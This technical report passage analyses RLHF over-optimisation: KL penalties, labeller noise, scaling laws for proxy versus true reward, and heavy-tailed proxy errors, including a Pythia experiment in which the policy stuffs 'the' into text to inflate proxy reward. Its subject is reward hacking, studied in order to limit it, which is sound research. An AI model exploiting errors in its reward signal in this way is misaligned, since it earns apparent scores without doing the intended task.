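### What the noise does to errors in the score

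Noise in the policy's choices does not make it safer by cancelling errors in r̂. The Gumbel noise is drawn afresh each time the policy samples a response, so it averages out over many samples, but the error in r̂ for a given response is the same on every draw.

A larger β makes the policy follow such errors less sharply but never reverses them. An overrated response always has higher odds against correctly scored ones than accurate scores would have given it. The noise blurs differences in score according to their size, whether they are real or mistaken. The penalty therefore protects well against many small errors but poorly against a few large ones. At β = 1, an error of 0.2 points multiplies the odds by 1.2, and an error of 5 points multiplies them by 148.

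Protection against small errors is still worth having. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) proves that in games between learning agents who respond noisily and avoid risk, small changes in the estimated payoffs change the agents' policies only a little. If agents maximise exactly, arbitrarily small changes can make the equilibrium jump.

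For a single policy and a fixed proxy, the bound is easy to derive. If every score changes by at most ε, then r̂/β and ln Z each change by at most ε/β, so no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β). With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.5, so retraining the reward model cannot change the policy drastically if the scores shift only slightly. With ε = 3 the factor is about 160,000, and the bound rules out almost no change in the policy.

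### How consistent the labellers are

RLHF uses logit choice twice. The policy responds to the proxy with noise of size β, and the Bradley–Terry model behind the proxy treats the labellers as logit choosers too. Let κ be the size of a labeller's noise in units of true reward. The labeller prefers response i to response j with odds of exp((r_i − r_j)/κ). Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model without κ, so with plentiful data the fitted score r̂ approaches r/κ plus a constant.

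The scale of the proxy therefore depends on how consistent the labellers were. Substituting r/κ for r̂ gives weights of π_ref · exp(r/(κβ)), so the policy depends on κ and β only through their product. The table covers two responses that differ by one unit of true reward and are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Labeller noise κ | Labellers who prefer the better response | Gap in proxy reward | Odds for the better response at β = 0.5 | β that gives odds of 7.4 |
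|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 2 | 55 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.25 |

Replacing hurried labellers with careful ones while keeping β fixed weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Using β = 0.5 in two projects gives the same penalty strength only if their reward models have the same scale.

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of the gap in proxy reward between two responses. If every pair of responses were equally far apart and all labellers shared the same preferences, each labeller would have to choose the better response 84% of the time to produce that rate. The gap would then be about 1.65 points of proxy reward, and at β = 0.5 the policy would multiply the odds in favour of the better response by 27.

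Labeller noise also gives β a natural unit. At β = 1, a policy choosing between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy picks each as often as a single labeller would prefer it. At β = 0.1, it behaves like a panel of ten independent labellers whose verdict counts only if unanimous. If 70% of labellers prefer response A, such a panel favours A by about 4,800 to 1. But the policy multiplies one learned score by ten rather than combining ten independent judgements, so it also multiplies any bias the labellers share.

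All this assumes that one κ describes every labeller and every comparison. Suppose half the labellers prefer the better of two responses 95% of the time and the other half choose at random. Together they prefer it 72.5% of the time, so a model fitted to this pair alone gives a reward gap of 0.97 points, while the careful labellers' choices imply 2.94. If the worse response is so bad that careful labellers reject it 99.9% of the time, the gap implied by their choices grows to 6.9 points, but the fitted gap grows only to 1.10. With half the labels random, the fitted gap can never exceed ln 3. Assuming uniform noise therefore makes a disastrous response look barely worse than a poor one, and no single β can restore both gaps.

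Noise that varies by subject can even reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose labellers judge style consistently (κ = 0.5) and factual accuracy inconsistently (κ = 2), and the reward model adds the two. One unit of style then earns 2 points and one unit of accuracy earns 0.5. A response that is one unit more accurate but half a unit less stylish is better by half a unit of true reward, yet its proxy reward is half a point lower. Lowering β makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one.

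The people whose writing and decisions shaped the reference policy also chose noisily. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) assumes a rationality model for the humans who generated a language model's training data, and uses it to connect language models' decisions to follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each option's record and picks the option with the best total. If such people chose good responses more often than bad ones, then ln π_ref contains information about the true reward. In the extreme case where π_ref is proportional to exp(r/κ'), for some noise level κ', the tilted policy is proportional to exp(r/κ' + r̂/β). The reference policy then acts as a second estimate of quality, with its own errors, and lowering β gives the proxy more weight.

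### Equilibrium when others also choose noisily

In a game, each option's payoff depends on what the other players do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that every player responds noisily to expected payoffs and expects the others to do the same. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when everyone responds to it. With logit noise, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, as the noise vanishes.

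Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The row player earns 4 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and 0 otherwise. The column player earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses heads 50% of the time, despite its larger payoff, because the column player could exploit any other frequency. The column player chooses heads 20% of the time. With logit noise at β = 1, these frequencies rise to 72% for the row player and 39% for the column player. The row player now favours heads because of the larger payoff, and the column player only partly exploits this.

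McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments, but a good fit is weak evidence unless the form of the noise is fixed beforehand. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general version of the model can match any behaviour in any such game, even with strong restrictions on the errors.

None of the fixed-point reasoning applies to a fixed proxy. The score of a response stays the same however often the policy produces it, so reweighting the reference policy once gives the optimal policy. Evans and Ganesh use rock-paper-scissors to show what changes when payoffs depend on how others play. Knowing the best reply to a perfect opponent doesn't help a player against one who always picks scissors, so adding noise to fully trained agents afterwards is not the same as training them among noisy opponents.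 RLHF comes closer to a game if developers collect new comparisons from the optimised policy and retrain the reward model on them, because the score then depends on the policy.

### Playing close to humans in Diplomacy

Game-playing programs have provided some of the clearest experiments on using KL penalties to keep a policy close to human behaviour. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained policies to imitate human players, then used search to look for better moves while penalising KL divergence from the imitation policy. Their λ is the penalty coefficient β in this report. With a uniform reference policy, their method converges to McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium. Using the imitation policy as the reference adds a human prior to that model.

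In chess, the imitation model for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of human moves. Search with a moderate penalty predicted 54.3%, and search with a much weaker penalty predicted 52.4%. In Go, the figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. With some settings, search won more than 90% of games against the plain imitation model and still predicted human moves better. The search algorithm in these two games penalises a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, but Jacob and colleagues did not find this difference critical.

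They also tested no-press Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move armies around a map of Europe simultaneously and may not exchange messages. Cooperation matters, so understanding how humans play is useful. At β = 0.1 their program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty, β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. In a mixed pool of programs the advantage was small, at 32.9% against 31.3% for the best unpenalised search program, with standard errors of 0.7 points each.

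Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, applied the penalty during training as well. Their program, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow human convention, and draws each player's β from a set of values between 0.0001 and 0.1. On most turns it chooses its own moves using the lowest value. It therefore separates the penalty strength used to model people from the one used to act, which the standard RLHF objective does not do.

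Four programs each played 50 games in a tournament with 62 human participants. In every game, one program played against six people, so an even share of the points was 14.3%.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, β of 0.01 or 0.1 in training | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, β of 0.0001 or 0.1 in training | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Trained as a best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 |
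| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the participants with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that it beats the best humans, or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer.

The most useful comparison for RLHF is with DNVI, a program that did not enter the tournament. DNVI started from human imitation, as an RLHF policy starts from its reference, but had no penalty to keep it there. Its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. Against a population of other programs it scored 15%, barely above the 13% of DORA, which started from random networks, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Under continued optimisation, a policy that started from human imitation stayed close to human play only when it had the penalty.

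The improvement in score carries over less well to RLHF. Diplomacy programs are given the rules for winning, though they estimate the value of positions with a learned network. They lack information about how other players will behave, which the human reference supplies. In RLHF the reference helps only to the extent that it makes bad responses rare. One of Jacob and colleagues' theorems does carry over. In the long run, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most the largest possible reward divided by β. For a fixed proxy, this is because the reference itself has zero KL penalty, so a policy whose KL divergence exceeded the range of scores divided by β would do worse on the penalised objective than the reference. With scores between 0 and 5 and β = 1, the limit is 5 nats. The tilted policy in the three-response example has a divergence of 0.66 nats.

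### Designing rewards for a noisy responder

A designer who knows that an agent will respond noisily can allow for this in the reward. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a leader who tries to steer a follower's behaviour by changing the follower's rewards within a limited budget. Their main application is computer security, where a defender places decoys to mislead an attacker.

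The smallest reward that works on a follower who maximises perfectly often leaves that follower indifferent between the behaviour the leader wants and some alternative, and relies on the follower to break the tie in the leader's favour. A follower who breaks the tie the other way, perceives the rewards slightly differently or chooses noisily may behave quite differently. Wu and colleagues instead look for a reward that still works after small changes. They prove that one exists if the leader can achieve the best outcome without using the whole budget. In their experiments, this reward was more robust than the standard solution in every test case.

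The required margin is simple to compute for the tilted policy. To choose a good response over a single alternative 95% of the time, the policy needs odds of 19 to 1. The good response must therefore lead in proxy reward by at least

β · (ln 19 + ln(π_ref(alternative) / π_ref(good))).

If the alternative is nine times as common under the reference, the margin is 2.6 points at β = 0.5 and 5.1 points at β = 1. A developer who raises β to guard against exploits therefore also raises the margin by which the reward model must score good but unusual responses above common ones.

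## Predicting how much true reward a given KL buys

Before training, a designer can estimate how much true reward a policy optimised for the proxy will gain at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. The estimate depends on how widely true reward varies among the reference policy's responses and on which of those responses the proxy misjudges.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an error, and that under the reference policy the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_v² and σ_x². The weight exp(λ r̂) is then a product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so it reweights each separately. Multiplying a normal density in z with variance σ² by exp(λz) and renormalising raises its mean by λσ² and leaves its variance unchanged. The mean true reward therefore rises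 by λσ_v², the mean error by λσ_x², and the mean proxy reward by λ(σ_v² + σ_x²).

Moving the mean of a normal distribution by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) from the original. Adding the two parts gives

KL = λ²(σ_v² + σ_x²) / 2.

Solving for λ and substituting gives the forecast:

gain in true reward = ρ · σ_v · √(2 KL),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference.

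With both variances equal to 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, λ is 2.83. The proxy reward rises by 5.66 and the true reward by 2.83, so half of the apparent gain is exploitation. With a perfect proxy, the true reward would rise by 4 at the same divergence, a gain that takes 16 nats with the imperfect proxy. Each additional nat also adds less true reward, from 1.00 for the first to 0.17 for the ninth.

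The true reward never falls in this model, because its covariance with the proxy stays at σ_v² however strong the tilt is. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for small, bounded errors instead of normal ones. They saw the true reward decline in their experiments, so they concluded that real reward models must break these assumptions.

### Where a peak comes from

A decline needs errors that grow more common among high-scoring responses. Rescale the proxy so that its scores under the reference follow a standard normal distribution, call the rescaled score u, and suppose that responses scoring u have an average true reward of

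a·u − b·u², with a and b positive.

The first term rewards higher scores, and the second describes a proxy that becomes less trustworthy the further a score lies from the average. Tilting by exp(λu) moves the mean of u from 0 to λ and keeps its variance at 1, so the average of u² rises from 1 to λ² + 1. The gain in true reward is therefore aλ − bλ². The KL divergence is λ²/2. Writing d for its square root gives λ = √2·d and

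gain = d(√2·a − 2b·d).

The gain peaks at λ = a/(2b), where the divergence is a²/(8b²) nats, and returns to zero at four times that divergence.

The table compares three proxies when the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The last two both have a correlation of 0.7 with the true reward. The curved one has a = 0.7 and b = 0.1.

| KL (nats) | Gain, perfect proxy | Gain, independent errors | Gain, curved proxy |
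|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 12.5 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| 24.5 | 7.00 | 4.90 | 0.00 |

At 24.5 nats, the same correlation is compatible with a gain of 4.9 or no gain, so the designer also needs to know b. The designer can estimate b by labelling responses from the reference and fitting a quadratic. In this example, 500 labels give b a standard error of about 0.022. That is small enough to detect the curvature, but changing b by one standard error moves the peak from about 6 nats to about 4 or 10, depending on the direction. The fit also has to extrapolate, because the average true reward starts to fall at scores above 3.5, and only about one reference response in 4,300 scores that high.

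### A limit that applies to every policy

The forecasts so far assume a normal distribution. A more general limit follows from the fact that no policy's penalised objective can exceed β ln Z. Since that holds for any score, it gives an inequality for any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π, π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(f)].

This is the entropy inequality. Now let f be t times the amount by which a response's true reward exceeds the reference average, for some positive t. If the true reward is normal with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. For a wider class of distributions, called sub-Gaussian, the term is at most t²σ²/2 for some σ. The class includes every bounded reward. Dividing by t gives

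gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing t = √(2 KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

A perfect proxy with normally distributed rewards reaches this limit exactly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* applies the limit to both the tilted policy and best-of-n, and stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed it, because σ depends only on the reference policy's rewards. The limit is higher when those rewards have a heavier upper tail. For sub-gamma distributions, it rises to σ√(2 KL) + c·KL for some constant c.

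The same inequality works in the other direction, so a sub-Gaussian true reward cannot fall by more than σ√(2 KL) either. It also limits how much the proxy's errors can inflate the score, unless those errors are heavy-tailed, a case the next section covers.

The limit can be a very loose forecast. A bounded reward always satisfies the condition with σ equal to half its range. In the three-response example, true rewards run from −5 to 2, so σ is 3.5. At 0.33 nats, the limit is a gain of 2.8, while the tilted policy gains 0.30.

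### From proxy gain to true gain

A designer can observe the proxy's gain and wants to know how much of it is real. Let e be the proxy's error, measured from its average under the reference, and let π* be the policy that the same λ would produce from the true reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* proves that

true gain ≤ proxy gain − β ln E_π*[exp(λe)].

The term after the minus sign measures how much the proxy overestimates the responses an ideal policy would give. It is close to the average overestimate when λ is small and approaches the largest one as λ grows. Subtracting β · KL(π_λ, π*) as well turns the inequality into an equality. In the model with independent errors and unit variances, the proxy gains 2λ and each subtraction removes λ/2, leaving the true gain of λ.

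The paper explains the eventual drop in true reward by assuming that the overestimation term is at least a fixed multiple of KL(π*, π_ref), so that a loss proportional to KL is subtracted from a gain proportional to its square root. This nearly assumes the conclusion. With independent normal errors, the overestimation term grows in proportion to λ while the divergence grows in proportion to λ², so no fixed multiple holds for every λ, and the true reward never falls. Whether a particular reward model behaves this way has to be measured.

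Best-of-n has a simpler guarantee when the proxy is never wrong by more than ε in either direction. The true and proxy gains then differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the largest change best-of-n makes to the probability of any set of responses. For best-of-2 that distance is at most 0.25, so if the proxy is wrong by up to one point, the two gains differ by at most half a point. For best-of-16 the distance is at most 0.78, which raises the limit to about 1.6 points.

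### Accuracy matters where the policy goes

Mean squared error is a more familiar measure of a reward model than the exponential average above, and it also gives a bound. Training on r̂ instead of r produces π_λ instead of π*. Judged by the true reward minus the KL penalty, π_λ falls short of the best attainable value by β · KL(π_λ, π*). Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove that this shortfall is at most

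λ · E_πλ[(r̂ − r)²],

where the average runs over responses from the optimised policy. Their proof in fact gives half of this amount.

The result requires a proxy that never scores a response below its true reward. Hong and colleagues study a learner that meets this condition by adding an uncertainty bonus to every score. An ordinary reward model does not meet it, but if no error exceeds ε in size, adding ε to every score makes every error lie between 0 and 2ε without changing the policy. With the tighter constant, the shortfall is then at most 2λε². At λ = 1, errors of up to 0.2 points reduce the objective by at most 0.08. For errors of up to 5 points the bound is 50, which is too large to be useful.

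The three-response example satisfies the condition as it stands, since its only error is the 10-point overestimate of the exploit. The mean squared error is 0.1 under the reference and 8.3 under the tilted policy at λ = 1, because the exploit is 83 times as likely there. The actual shortfall is 0.75, so the tighter bound of 4.2 is correct but too pessimistic. A designer who put the reference's mean squared error into the formula would expect a shortfall of at most 0.05, one fifteenth of the actual figure.

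Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse what this means for training the reward model. In their highly simplified setting, each prompt–response pair is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the true reward is a polynomial function, with an upper limit, of the vector's component along one hidden direction. A two-layer network learns first the direction and then the shape of the polynomial from noisy reward labels. They judge the network by the true reward of the policy it produces, because exponentiating the score amplifies errors among high-scoring responses.

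To fit the shape, Higuchi and colleagues weight each example by exp(y/β), where y is its noisy label, so that the fit concentrates on the region where the policy will operate. A more practical version takes the weights from an earlier, frozen reward model. Lowering β raises the reward that a perfect fit could earn, but it also increases the learning error, so their guarantee holds only for a range of β. Errors in the frozen model narrow that range. If β is too low while the network is learning the hidden direction, a few misleading examples with high rewards dominate the training, so they let the designer use a higher β for this feature-learning stage and a lower one for the final policy.

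The learning error grows so fast because fewer of the labelled examples are effectively usable as KL rises. If the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy, reweighting n examples from the reference to match the tilted policy leaves an effective sample size of about n · exp(−2 KL). With 100,000 labelled responses, that is about 1,800 for a policy at 2 nats and about 12 for one at 4.5 nats.

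### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of true reward against KL in 2022, using their gold model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one, and the team held out a tenth for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

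For each method they looked for a formula that gives the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: gain = d(A − B·d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(A − B·ln d)

They fitted the constants A and B separately for the two methods. The best-of-n law has the same form as the curved model above, with A = √2·a and B = 2b. The curved model doesn't derive the best-of-n law, because it describes a tilted policy, but the two kinds of policy are close. The highest of 1,000 standard normal scores averages 3.24, compared with 3.44 for a tilted policy at the same KL.

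Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the results well. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, and they say it probably does not hold there.

Both laws imply that the peak is broad, so missing it by a factor of two in KL loses little true reward.

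| KL as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the KL at which true reward peaks loses less true reward than going to twice that KL. A designer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore aim for a KL below their best estimate of it.

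Larger proxies had smaller values of B, so the gold reward peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. In reinforcement learning, a single value of A fitted every proxy size. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in A mainly to noise unrelated to quality, and B mainly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

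They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This seems to conflict with the argument that accuracy under the reference is not enough. The most likely explanation is that their reward models shared an architecture and a source of data, so models with smaller errors on ordinary responses also had smaller errors on extreme ones. A reward model from another family, or one trained on different comparisons, might not follow the pattern.

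The laws describe averages over many prompts. Single prompts can depart from them widely, so inspecting a few would not have revealed the trend. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the three.

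KL was a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it, both to reach the peak gold reward and to decline from it. A trained policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL value that works for best-of-n is therefore little help in deciding when to stop a PPO run.

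### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy optimising a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given KL, runs with a penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without one, but no more gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping an unpenalised run early would. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

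The first of these findings agrees with the theory, since the tilted policy earns the most proxy reward possible at its KL. The theory does not guarantee that true reward also rises, because a better optimiser of the proxy may find more of the proxy's errors at the same KL. On this evidence, β determines where a policy falls on the curve, while the proxy and the reference determine the curve's shape.

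Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, which slows the drift from the reference even when β is zero. The experiment therefore compared an explicit penalty with a milder, implicit one. An optimiser without this limit might depend more on the explicit penalty.

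Their law also predicts the effect of retraining the reward model during the run. If k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, cover the same total distance d, and A and B stay the same in every round, the gain increases by B·d·ln k over that of a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This assumes that distances, not divergences, add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

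### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes that the attainable gain grows in proportion to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

The K part is the limit σ√(2K) derived above. The M part comes from a model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Responses that nobody compared have an average expected reward, so choosing among them gains nothing. The best that any policy can do is to find the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, which gives

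gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The paper shows that a policy can come close by constructing a dataset of comparisons between every pair of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy chooses the highest-ranked relevant response from a pool whose size depends on K. For large M and K, its gain approaches the same formula with p√(2M) in place of 1 + 2pM. The two results differ by a factor of about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result, because averaging over many comparisons per response recovers nearly the same ranking.

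The paper's advice is to let K grow in step with ln(pM). This is hard to turn into a number because nobody knows the value of p, which measures how well comparisons carry over between prompts. With M = 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p = 1 and 8.7 if p = 0.01.

The theorem also shows where true reward stops improving as more KL is allowed, but not where it starts to fall. The proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so its average gain equals the true gain, and allowing more KL can never reduce it. The paper's warning that a larger K risks over-optimisation rests instead on how real reward models behave.

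In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The reference, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. The team varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then scored 8,192 new responses to each of 128 other prompts. They optimised each proxy by best-of-n or by tilting and recorded the highest gold reward reached during optimisation. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

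The next table gives the share of variance (R²) in that peak reward explained by three formulas, each with two fitted constants.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √ln M | ln M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
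| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M, and growth in proportion to M fits even worse. The evidence for √ln M over ln M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, ln M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two formulas in any of that proxy's four settings. With exact labels, the tests favoured √ln M for both larger proxies. Over this range of M, the curve of √ln M against ln M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise, so ten data points per setting can hardly distinguish the two formulas.

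The square-root formula predicts that going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the improvement already seen between 600 and 300,000, while the plain logarithm predicts 74%. Under both formulas, extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, and a modest increase in data justifies only a small increase in KL.

The gold rewards were not exactly normally distributed. For the four prompts the team examined, they leaned towards low scores, with fewer very good responses than a normal curve would predict. The logarithmic trend still appeared, which is some evidence that it does not depend on the details of the model. However, the best-of-n runs stopped at about 8 nats, and the experiments mainly tested the dependence on M.

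The curves in this study come entirely from selecting or reweighting responses that the reference policy had already written, with no policy training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used much more KL than selection did, so a PPO run may still be improving at the KL where these curves peak. A designer who forecasts a peak by reweighting should therefore record the proxy reward at that peak as well as the KL. The proxy reward is probably a better guide than KL to how far a trained policy has been optimised, provided that the final check uses fresh labels of true reward.

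## Checking whether extreme proxy errors defeat the penalty

The forecasts of true reward depend on very high proxy scores being rare enough under the reference for the KL penalty to limit their effect. They are rare enough if the normalising constant of the tilted policy, Z = E_ref[exp(λ r̂)], is finite. The maximum of the penalised objective is β ln Z, so if Z is infinite, the objective is unbounded and the tilted policy does not exist.

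### Light, exponential and heavy tails

Z depends on how quickly high scores become rare. In the table, s is the scale of an exponential tail, so a score s points higher is e times rarer.

| Upper tail of the proxy | Example | Z | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Normal distribution | Finite for every λ | Exists at every β |
| Exponential | P(r̂ > t) = exp(−t/s) | Finite only for λ below 1/s | Exists only for β above s |
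| Heavy | P(r̂ > t) = 1/t² | Infinite for every positive λ | Exists at no β |

An exponential tail therefore puts a lower limit on β. With s = 1, an optimal policy exists only if β is greater than 1. The tilted policy's average proxy reward is then 1/(1 − λ), where λ = 1/β, which gives 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01.

With a heavy tail, no β is large enough. Take the Pareto distribution in the table's last row, with scores starting at 1. A score above 10,000 has a reference probability of one in 100 million, and such scores average 20,000. Now raise their total probability to 0.001 and scale everything else down to make room. This adds about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the mean proxy reward, and the KL divergence is

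0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

If the proxy were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 would require a KL divergence of 200 nats. When the proxy error is heavy-tailed, higher thresholds give even more proxy gain per nat.

| Threshold | Reference probability | Raised to | Added proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 |
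| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.0197 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |

Between the top two rows, the gain grows a hundredfold while the KL less than doubles. Reward grows in proportion to the threshold, but KL grows only with its logarithm, so for any β, the gain exceeds the KL penalty once the threshold is high enough.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum and Z is finite. But this gives little protection if the maximum is large. Suppose one response scores 10,000 and has a reference probability of 10⁻⁸, while all the others score about 2. The tilted policy gives that response more than half the probability once β falls below about 540.

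### What heavy tails make possible

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the consequences for RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error.

Their Theorem 1 generalises the Pareto example. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(r̂ > t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

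For light tails, by contrast, Theorem 2 shows that a limited KL divergence permits only a limited change in the mean, and that this change goes to zero as the KL divergence does. This also follows from the entropy inequality.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of numbers to language models. The new policy gives each response its original probability times a factor that depends only on the response's score, and the policy's token probabilities follow from this distribution. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the policy's KL is no larger than the KL between the new and original score distributions.

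Together, the three theorems show that if the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL, while their true reward stays at about the reference's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the true reward fails to improve but does not fall far. None of the three theorems assumes that the error is independent of the true reward.

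### Whether training finds such policies

The theorems prove that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training will produce one. In the Pareto example, a million responses sampled from the reference have only about a 1% chance of including a score above 10,000, and reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both keep growing during training, which would allow the true reward to grow too. They expect little or no gain in true reward when training holds KL at a fixed target, but they base this on a toy model.

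Training can reach extreme scores gradually if the error increases with some ordinary feature of the text. To demonstrate this, researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. A reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to steer the KL towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many "the"s. Later its completions contained far more, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The bonus was artificial, and the researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the outcome.

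### When light tails are enough

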